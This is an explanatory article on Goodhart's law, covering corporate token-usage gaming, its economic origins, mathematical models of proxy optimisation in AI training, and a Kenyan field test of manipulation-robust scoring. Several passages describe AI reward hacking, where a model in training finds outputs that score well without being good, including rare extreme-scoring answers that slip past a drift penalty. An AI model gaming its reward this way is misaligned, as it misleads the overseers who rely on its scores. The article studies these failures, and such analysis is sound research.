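# Goodhart's law in decision rules that use a few measurable signals

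## How a useful signal stops being useful

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once someone uses it to control, reward or choose. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who stated it in 1975 while advising the Bank of England. Writers on public policy, schooling and machine learning have since proposed their own versions. The law applies most directly to decision rules based on a few easily measured quantities, such as a credit score or a waiting time. People disagree about whether such simple rules are easier or harder to cheat than complicated ones.

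### Counting tokens at Amazon and Meta

In the spring of 2026 some employees at Amazon and Meta ran AI tools on pointless work to raise their usage figures. Both companies counted usage in tokens, the small units of text that an AI model processes. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, published on 12 May, Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards. Staff told the newspaper that colleagues were generating unnecessary activity with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents that carry out tasks in workplace software. Amazon had said its usage figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures anyway.

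The Information had broken the Meta story in April. An employee had built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. According to Munis (2026), who relayed the report, it tracked more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees across the company used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average per employee. Some people simply left agents running for hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting.

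The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees and did not estimate how much of the usage was padding. Amazon's reaction is better evidence that the padding mattered. According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the company later abolished an internal ranking called Kirorank, and a senior vice president told staff that artificially inflated use had cost the company money. Meta also closed its leaderboard, but the closing message, which Gizmodo reproduced, gave the sharing of the leaderboard's data outside the company as the reason.

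The *goal* is what the decision-maker wants, which in this episode was presumably better or faster work. It is usually hard or impossible to measure when the decision is made. A *signal* is a measurable quantity that a decision rule takes as input, such as a token count. A *proxy* is a signal, or a score built from signals, that stands in for the goal. A *decision rule* is a fixed mapping from signals to a decision, payment, rank or reward, such as sorting employees by token count and displaying the top 250. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people, firms or a training algorithm search for ways to raise the proxy.

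*Gaming* means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the goal. An employee who learns to use AI well and finishes more work will also use more tokens, and that is not gaming. A software engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about gaming token use by asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it prototype a feature the engineer did not intend to work on. The engineer only wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI and did not care about any leaderboard. Such padding cost the employee almost nothing because the employer paid for the tokens.

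### What Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell claimed

Goodhart's version came from a failed equation. In 1970 the Bank of England published research by Goodhart and colleagues which suggested that the British public's demand for money followed a stable pattern. The Bank reasoned that if demand was predictable, it could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone, and used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Lending and broad money then grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the equation broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime, under which banks competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

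Goodhart noticed that, across countries, the relationship that broke down most emphatically was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain, the equation for a narrower measure, which the Bank had not preferred, held up. So at a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry adds that an authority wants to show that it has met the target it set, and may therefore change its own behaviour or ignore it when others manipulate the result. Later retellings often omit this point.

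Robert Lucas, an American economist, reached a related conclusion by deduction. Forecasters at the time fitted equations to past data, then used them with the same coefficients to compare untried policies. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy people expect. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

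One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists had read off historical data. Suppose each seller sees the price in one market only, and cannot tell stronger demand for the product from a general rise in prices. Sellers then produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected:

output = trend + a × (inflation − expected inflation)

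While average inflation stays the same, expected inflation is constant, and the data show a steady link between inflation and output. A government that tries to exploit the link by holding inflation permanently higher will raise expected inflation by the same amount. The bracket then averages zero again and output returns to its trend, even though nobody in the model has cheated. The equation still works well for short-term forecasting as long as policy doesn't change, so predictive success is weak evidence that a signal will remain reliable when someone uses it to control the outcome.

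In the same decade, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, was writing about the evaluation of public programmes. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), says that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but his examples show the two effects separately. Police forces under pressure to solve a high share of crimes could leave complaints unrecorded, which made the statistic inaccurate. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some they had not committed, which distorted the justice process itself.

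The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. Her wording is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since Goodhart claimed only a tendency. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) credits Campbell with seeing the problem first.

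### Four ways for a proxy and its goal to part

These claims use overlapping names for different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant sort by mechanism. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above a cut-off c. They call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse, and they distinguish four ways this can happen.

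The *regressional* route requires only an imperfect measure. If the metric is the goal plus random error (M = G + noise), cases with a very high M tend to have both a high G and positive noise, so their G is on average lower than M suggests. If G and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, someone who scores 20 points above average on M is expected to be only 10 points above average on G. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height and ability are correlated but the few best players are unlikely to be the few tallest. Picking tall people still works better than picking at random. A more accurate measure narrows the gap between M and G but doesn't eliminate it unless the measure is exact.

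In the *extremal* case, selection favors values so extreme that the old relationship between the signal and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so a reading near the top of the dial goes with more damage than its readings in ordinary weather would predict. The formula can also be at fault. A curve may look straight over the observed range, and a straight-line rule fitted there will mislead beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a preference for simpler measures as one cause of this problem, which counts against simple rules.

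*Causal* failure results from the regulator's own intervention. Students who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front row to raise their grades, the relationship will probably disappear, even though no student has tried to deceive anyone. Motivated students had been choosing those seats, and the seats had done little for them.

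If the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, they will compete for the front row, and the grades will measure learning less accurately. This is the *adversarial* route, in which other people cause the collapse by pursuing their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant call the cases caused by an incentive "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that colonial authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect it.

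The idle agents at Meta are an example of adversarial Goodhart. Even without padding, the ranking would have been an unreliable measure of productivity. The heaviest users would not have been exactly the most productive employees, and someone at 400 times the average is far outside the range where anyone could have checked that more tokens meant more work.

Pressure on a proxy can come from selecting among existing results or from behaviour that changes in response to the proxy, and the two call for different tests. A company might promote the heaviest users in last year's token logs, which no employee had expected it to consult. Nobody can change last year's behaviour, so the errors are regressional or extremal, and the company can estimate them by checking the quality of work for a sample of the people in the logs. A published leaderboard changes what people do from then on. The company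 cannot estimate the size of that change from old records, because they predate it. A proxy can therefore pass every test on historical data and still fail in use. AI models can also respond to a proxy in this way, and researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. Mathematical models help distinguish cases where the gap between score and quality only wastes effort from those where it does harm.

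Campbell's comparison of Chicago's vote counts and census illustrates how the trustworthiness of a figure depends on its use. People trusted the census but distrusted the vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while little of political importance had depended on the census until shortly before Campbell wrote.

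### What "simple" can mean

People who argue about whether simple rules are easy to game often mean different things by "simple." They may mean that a rule uses few signals, has a plain formula, ends in a sharp threshold, or is known to everyone. These properties can occur separately, and each affects gaming differently.

When a rule uses few signals, people have few numbers to manipulate, and someone who wants to climb a token ranking only has to raise one. Manheim argues that adding metrics, even weaker ones, tends to make gaming harder because they usually call for different behaviour and partly conflict. For example, running an idle agent doesn't help an employee whose colleagues also review the quality of the work. Campbell assumed much the same, but noted that an earlier critic of performance measures doubted it. The doubt is reasonable, because each added signal is another number to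 manipulate, and the extra signals don't prevent gaming if one that is easy to game carries a large weight.

A plain formula is one that a person can write down and work out by hand. It can have many inputs, such as a checklist of forty yes-or-no questions at one point each. A learned rule, whose form and weights a computer fits to data, may take a single input and transform it in ways that nobody could put into words. People subject to a plain formula can work out how much each change in their behaviour would alter their score. The designer can too, which makes it easier to do what Manheim calls pre-gaming, which is to imagine the likely tricks and block them before adopting the metric.

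A decision rule can apply a sharp threshold to any score, including one from a very complicated model. Manheim counts limited targets among the defences against gaming, because having to meet a standard puts less pressure on a metric than having to maximise it. Someone who has met the standard has no reason to raise the metric further, whereas a leaderboard rewards every additional token. However, a threshold can cause problems for scores close to it.

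Whether a rule is disclosed is separate from how complex it is. A rule is disclosed if the people it judges know its signals and weights, and secret if they don't. A government can publish a formula of a hundred terms, and a manager can keep a one-line rule private. Manheim notes that people cannot game a metric they do not know about, though secrecy undermines trust and the sense of fair treatment. Lucas's argument favors disclosure, because outsiders can hope to forecast how people will respond to a policy change only when it is an announced and well-understood change of rule. Secrecy may therefore make a rule harder to evaluate in advance as well as harder to game.

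Meta's leaderboard was simple in all these ways. It used one signal and a plain count, had a cut-off at 250 names, and was fully visible to staff. We therefore can't tell from its failure alone which of these properties caused the harm.

### Thresholds and bunching

A threshold rule changes its decision when a score crosses a cut-off. Suppose a school gives a scholarship to every pupil who scores 60 marks or more. A pupil on 59 needs one more mark, a pupil on 40 needs twenty, and a pupil on 75 needs none. If the scholarship is worth the effort of gaining three marks but not four, pupils who would have scored 57, 58 or 59 will raise their scores to 60, and other pupils' scores will stay the same. If 100 pupils would otherwise have scored each mark, 400 will now score 60 and none will score 57, 58 or 59.

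*Bunching* is an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. The pattern is blurred in real data because people differ in how much they value the prize and how precisely they can control their score. An analyst can still fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, extend it across the region around the threshold, and compare it with the actual counts there. The excess above the curve and the shortfall below it give a rough estimate of the size of the response.

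That response may not be gaming. The pupils may have gained their three marks by studying, in which case the goal rose along with the proxy. Or a lenient examiner may have rounded up their marks when the pupils had done nothing. Telling these explanations apart requires an independent measure of the goal, such as a later exam on the same material.

A smooth distribution does not prove that nobody is gaming a rule. Pupils who do not know where the cut-off is, or cannot control their marks precisely, will overshoot it by varying amounts and leave no spike. Gaming is even harder to detect when the cut-off is a rank, like the top 250 at Meta. Each person who enters the list pushes someone else out, so the number of tokens needed for a place keeps rising and there is no fixed point where people would cluster.

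## When optimising a proxy harms the goal

Random error in a proxy usually makes the results disappointing but not harmful. Optimising the proxy harder sets back the goal only if there is another problem. The proxy may omit something that competes for the same resources, its largest errors may occur among the highest scores, or a limit on what is possible may turn the search in a bad direction. Each of these problems has its own mathematical model.

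### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and relies on a machine to improve them. The person's utility, which is the goal, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person can name only some of the attributes, so the machine optimises a proxy built from those and ignores the rest. The only assumption about how the machine searches is that it eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

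Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some point, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could use to increase an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its highest value and the process had not settled.

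Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities. Their squares may total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. The paper plots a run in which utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. We calculated the figures in the table ourselves for one possible run, with every floor at zero.

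| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy (first two) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough room to raise revenue by about seven times as much, because the attributes are squared and lowering a high one frees more room than raising a low one uses. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the exchange is one for one and utility is at its maximum. By (7, 7, 1, 1), raising revenue a little more means giving up seven times as much diversity. The proxy improves throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would miss the fall in utility. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains 0.14 and utility loses almost 1.9.

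Utility ends higher when the proxy includes more signals. If the proxy is the unweighted sum of J of the four attributes, utility ends at 10 × √J, which is 10 for one signal, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. With three signals, the website's utility ends above its starting value of 16, even though the machine has driven the fourth attribute to zero. Theorem 1 is therefore not enough to establish harm, which also depends on how bad the outcome is when the omitted attributes reach their minimum.

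Theorem 2 guarantees that optimising any proxy that omits an attribute can bring utility down to any level, however low, if the missing attribute's floor is low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of combinations that the resources allow and that are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to something either unaffordable or worth less than u. If compactness fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

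*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosopher's reply to the theorem, gives a two-attribute example of how the floor affects utility. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. With a floor of zero, the machine ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. With a floor of −10, it would give up ten more units of y to gain about 0.07 of x, ending near x = 4.32 and y = −10, for a utility of about −5.7.

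Compactness fails when a trade stays worthwhile forever. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x allows another unit of y, which adds twice as much utility, so the proxy and the goal reach their maximum together. Optimising the proxy does harm only if the trade gets worse as it continues, either because each extra unit adds less utility or because it uses more resources.

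Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a high floor can prevent the harm. In the first example, someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends slightly better off at 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best feasible outcome keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor, so maximising the proxy cannot produce the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and any feasible outcome with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance is easier to check against a real case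 than compactness, but harm can occur without it. The website at (1, 1, 7, 7) does not satisfy Actual Balance, because a site with no diversity could still be worth 17.3 if it divided its resources evenly among the other three attributes. Maximising the two-signal proxy still does harm, because it eliminates well-being as well as diversity.

All these results describe the end state of optimisation. They give no estimate of how long the good phase lasts, and a decision-maker who stops early may never leave it. They also assume that the machine reads each signal correctly, so nobody in the model can raise the revenue figure without raising revenue.

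Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid any change to the missing attributes, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. On the website this would freeze everything at the start, because the resources are already fully used. The other is to keep changing the proxy so that it contains the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resource. On the website those are revenue and engagement until (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four are equal and the designers should stop. Neth answers that this requires measuring every attribute and its value, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest policy would be to watch how things are going overall and stop when they get worse.

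### Counting everything and weighing it wrongly

An obvious response to missing attributes is to include them all in the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the attributes model to such proxies. Its "tradeoff proxy" increases with every attribute people care about, but may trade one for another at the wrong rate.

Optimising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can rise without another falling. This rules out pure waste, but the frontier can include very poor outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible set is bounded, optimising some tradeoff proxy will bring the goal to a given level or below if and only if the goal is that low somewhere on the frontier. In their example, a program runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and has accurate figures for meals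 served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both is highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

On the website, a proxy that counts all four attributes but weights revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others ends near (9.9, 1, 1, 1), which we calculate is worth 12.8. The plain sum of two signals ended at 14.1. A proxy with more signals can therefore do more harm than one with fewer if its weights are uneven enough. This matters when comparing simple and learned rules, because each added signal brings another weight that someone has to get right.

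High average accuracy is no protection either. Cross and colleagues suppose that developers have tested a proxy and found that it rarely disagrees with human judgement. In one example, a railway junction has four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0 is right in three cases out of four, yet a program that maximises it will crash the trains. With more settings, the proxy could be wrong in only one case in a million and still lead to a crash. Cross and colleagues also prove that, for worlds that vary continuously, a disastrous proxy exists for any standard of agreement short of perfection. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the true value function at its worst point.

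These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked proxy is not particularly natural, and that under a strict test they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with people's values. Estimating the danger would require knowing which proxies a real training process tends to produce.

### Errors among the highest scores

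*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the score as the goal plus an error, without using attributes. Optimising the proxy harder means raising a cut-off and keeping only the cases that score above it. This fits a choice among things that already exist, such as grant proposals or candidate versions of a program. Whether it harms the goal depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

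The mildest case is the regressional one, with independent, normally distributed goal and error of equal variance. If both average zero, a score of 3 predicts a goal value of 1.5, so raising the cut-off keeps paying, at half the apparent rate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the rate when goal and error are related:

average goal above a high cut-off m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

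Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = b and c = 0, the fraction is one half.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for the sizes of cities or fortunes. When a proxy score is the sum of a normally distributed goal and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent case with an ordinary error.

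Consider a crude example, again with our own figures. A million people apply for a grant, and their merit follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scoring is perfect except that a clerical fault adds 10 points to one application in a thousand, at random. If the funder accepts everyone who scores above 2, average merit among those accepted is about 2.3. With a cut-off of 3 it drops to 1.9. With a cut-off of 4 it drops to 0.1, little better than a lottery, because almost everyone accepted has benefited from the fault. Since the fault has a fixed size, a cut-off well above 10 would begin to select for merit again. If the errors were heavy-tailed, there would be larger faults at every level, and raising the cut-off would never restore selection for merit.

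In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two contrasting results for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average goal value among the selected cases approaches the average for all cases as the cut-off rises. If extreme errors are rare enough, as with a normal distribution, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value among the selected cases rises without limit.

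Majka and El-Mhamdi classify the possible effects of Goodhart's law under ever-greater pressure to optimise the score. The effect is *benign* if the link between score and goal fades among the top scorers but the goal still goes to its maximum, as with normal errors. It is *weak* if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum. The earlier paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead used "weak" to mean that the correlation among top scorers falls to about zero, and "strong" to mean that it turns negative.

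The correlation can turn negative when the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern. A poor case needs a larger error than a good case to pass a high cut-off. Under a power law, errors that exceed a larger threshold tend to exceed it by more, so among the cases that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher. As the cut-off rises in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, the average value of the goal first improves and then drops sharply to what random choice would give. This Goodhart effect is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

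They draw a rule of thumb from this case for how selective to be. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping much less than the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few signals in lending or welfare are nearly that closely correlated with the goal. But the rule depends on the type of error. With normally distributed errors, selection remains useful far beyond these limits. In one of their examples where both the error and the goal have heavy tails, selection becomes counterproductive only at about the top one in four million.

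So far the errors have been unrelated to the goal. If the worst cases have the largest errors, a high cut-off will select them. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse an example in which a low goal value makes a huge error more likely, much as the weakest firms might exaggerate most in their accounts. As the cut-off rises, the average goal value among top scorers falls towards zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because an extreme error is then even stronger evidence of a very low goal value. Lighter tails are therefore reassuring only if the errors are unrelated to the goal.

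El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose users come to want whatever it has already shown them. The test used to choose the system underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 candidate systems, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true value, which would normally indicate a good test. Yet the candidate with the highest test score had a true value of 986, while the best available had 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the simulation is artificial, but it shows that a test can correlate well with true value overall and still select a candidate far worse than the best available.

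To investigate whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found none large enough to cause the failure. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the test examined scores rather than errors, and the errors are probably related to the goal. Other researchers have fitted curves to how a chatbot's quality changes as it is optimised for higher scores from such models.

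Kwa and colleagues also prove that heavy-tailed errors can make a common safeguard fail. The safeguard penalises a model in training for drifting from its original behaviour. Suppose a chatbot behaves normally except that, very rarely, it gives an answer that scores far more than it deserves. If the answer scores t and the chatbot gives it c times in every t, it adds about c to the average score. The larger t is, the rarer the answer can be for the same gain, and the penalty shrinks towards zero. Capping the score prevents this. Many simple scorecards already have a cap, because each item can add only a few points, whereas a formula that multiplies raw quantities may have none. The cap gives those scorecards a real advantage, which doesn't depend on having few signals.

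In all of these models, the errors do not depend on the cut-off, so the models leave out people who spend effort or money to change their signals when they learn that a rule rewards it.

### Why a reward can rise and then fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can first help the goal and then harm it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so it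 rises fastest in one fixed direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

A person walks north across a fenced field because the proxy rises fastest in that direction. The true reward rises fastest to the north-west, 45 degrees away, so each metre north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. Until the person reaches a fence, following any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases the true reward.

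Then the walker meets a slanting fence and follows it in the direction that leads partly north. If the fence runs east-north-east, each metre adds 0.38 to the proxy and subtracts 0.38 from the true reward. If it runs west-north-west, each metre still adds 0.38 to the proxy but also adds 0.92 to the true reward. The proxy is equally good in both cases, and whether it does harm depends on where the walker can go.

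During training, a policy may reach many boundaries of the set of achievable behaviours, and it has to change direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if training always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy gain per step never increases after a change of direction. Steps late in training are therefore the most likely to reduce the true reward. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes such a reduction less likely.

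The website example has the same geometry, except that the boundary is curved instead of made of flat faces. By our arithmetic, the angle between the proxy and utility is 60 degrees with one signal, 45 with two, 30 with three and zero with all four, and utility ends at 20 times the cosine of that angle. The four-signal proxy that gave revenue ten times the weight of each other signal is at 50 degrees, so it ended with less utility than the plain two-signal sum. In this example, the number of signals affects final utility only by changing the angle.

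Karwowski and colleagues use the angle to decide when to stop. Suppose a designer does not know the true reward but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

proxy gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × strength of the proxy

The strength is how much the proxy rises per unit of distance in its best direction, which for the walker is 1. A step whose gain is below the threshold would reduce at least one of the true rewards that the designer considers possible. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71, so the walker crosses the open field and stops at the fence, where the gain drops to 0.38. On the website, the same threshold stops the machine at the best point, (5, 5, 5, 5). The stop is exact because the true utility is as far from the proxy as the designer allowed for, and in the direction that makes continuing most harmful.

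When the true reward is not the worst one possible, the rule gives up some reward. A walker whose fence runs west-north-west also stops there and misses out on 0.92 of true reward for every further metre. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule with randomly generated rewards in small artificial environments such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 runs. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It therefore makes most sense where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

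The 19.3 per cent figure applies to those environments and rewards and is not an estimate of the chance of failure in a real application. The guarantee against a fall also no longer holds if the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer assumed. Calculating how far a policy has moved takes a lot of computation when there are many possible situations.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance where the turning point is, because they cannot fully write down what they want and training does not fully produce what they wrote. They conclude that optimisation of such systems should be limited, and they treat the strong outcome as the plausible default.

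The case for caution is sound, since every safe stopping point described here depends on knowing something about the gap between proxy and goal. The claim about the default is weaker, because whether the outcome is benign or strong depends on the size of the errors and their relation to the goal. Nobody has measured these for the systems as a whole, and the tests by Kwa and colleagues pointed mostly to light tails. Karwowski and colleagues are also more hopeful about measuring the gap. They suggest that a designer can estimate the angle from expert judgements where experts can judge the true reward directly, even if those judgements are expensive.

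## Scoring people by how they use their phones: a field experiment in Kenya

People who know what a decision rule rewards can change their behaviour to suit it, and how much they change depends on how difficult each change is for them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) measured this difficulty among smartphone owners in Nairobi. They used the measurements to design rules meant to stay accurate after people responded to them, then tested the rules with real money.

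The experiment imitated digital credit, small loans that people apply for on their phones. At the time, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. A lender's app typically records how applicants use their phones, and a rule learned from data turns these records into a credit score. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

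Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they made payments instead. They recruited 1,557 adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded more than 1,000 signals, including calls, texts, location and battery level. In the main test, the app offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. The goal in that case was to pay people according to their actual income, which they had reported in a survey when they joined. Making more calls that week could not change the income they had reported, so anyone who changed their phone use to get a larger payment was gaming the rule.

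### How a reward shifts behaviour

Suppose a rule pays b cents for each unit of a signal, such as a phone call. Moving the signal by d units from its natural level earns a person b × d. In the model, it also costs them ½ × c × d², where c is the manipulation cost. Squaring d makes each extra unit cost more than the last, as when someone runs out of people to ring. The person stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when c × d = b:

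shift in the signal = b ÷ c

With several signals, moving one can make another easier or harder to move. The costs then form a matrix C, a square table with a row and a column for each signal, and the formula becomes

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + C⁻¹β

Here β is the list of weights in the rule, and multiplying by C⁻¹, the inverse of the cost matrix, replaces dividing by c.

The shift raises the person's payment by b × (b ÷ c), or b² ÷ c, so doubling a weight quadruples the undeserved part of the payment. If the cost were the same for everyone, everyone would gain the same amount, and the designer could keep payments accurate by subtracting that amount from all of them. But the cost varies between people. Someone who can move a signal at half the usual cost gains twice as much, and the designer can't tell from the signal whether that gain reflects a real difference in income.

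Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule, chooses the constant α and the weights β that minimise the average of

(right payment − α − β × natural behaviour)²

The robust rule minimises the same kind of error for the behaviour that the rule itself will produce:

(right payment − α − β × (natural behaviour + C⁻¹β))²

The weights appear twice in the second expression because they are used to score behaviour and people change their behaviour in response to them. If every signal is very hard to change, C⁻¹ is close to zero and the two methods give nearly the same rule. If one signal is easy to change, the robust method usually gives it less weight.

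Gaming sometimes makes a rule more accurate, because it can itself be informative. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the people who deserved higher payments also found a signal easier to change, and gaming reduced the ordinary rule's average squared error from 24.6 to 20.5. When the deserving people found the signal harder to change, gaming raised the error to 80.1.

### Why retraining can go round in circles

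Another simulation, with 10,000 people and three signals, shows how badly a well-fitted rule can fail. The right payment is three times the first signal, plus small contributions from the other two and a little random noise. The first signal is also the easiest to manipulate. The manipulation costs of the three signals are 1, 2 and 4 for about half the people, and a tenth as much for the rest. The designer knows how much these costs vary but not whose are low. The loss in the table is the average squared error.

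| Rule | Weights on the three signals | Loss on training data | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| First retraining | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Second retraining | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Third retraining | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Robust rule | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Ordinary least squares recovers the true formula almost exactly, and its training loss of 0.25 is random noise. The loss in use follows from the first signal alone. With a weight of 3, a person whose cost is 1 raises the signal by 3 and is overpaid by 9 units. A person whose cost is 0.1 raises it by 30 and is overpaid by 90. Those errors squared are 81 and 8,100, which average about 4,090. Subtracting the average overpayment from everyone's payment would still leave errors of about 40 in each direction and a loss of roughly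 1,640.

Companies commonly respond to gaming by refitting the rule to recent data. After the first round, the first signal mostly shows who can game it easily, so the refitted rule gives it almost no weight. The rule instead estimates people's natural level of that signal from the other two, which are correlated with it. This works on the data already collected, but people then learn the new rule and start gaming the second and third signals. They no longer have a reason to game the first, so it is an excellent predictor again in the next batch of data, and refitting restores the original rule.

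The cycle continues even after about 1,000 rounds, when Björkegren and colleagues find losses of about 8,400 in one round and 1,100 in the next. The loss on the training data is below 2 in every round they report, so a company that checked only how well its rule fitted the latest data would not notice the problem.

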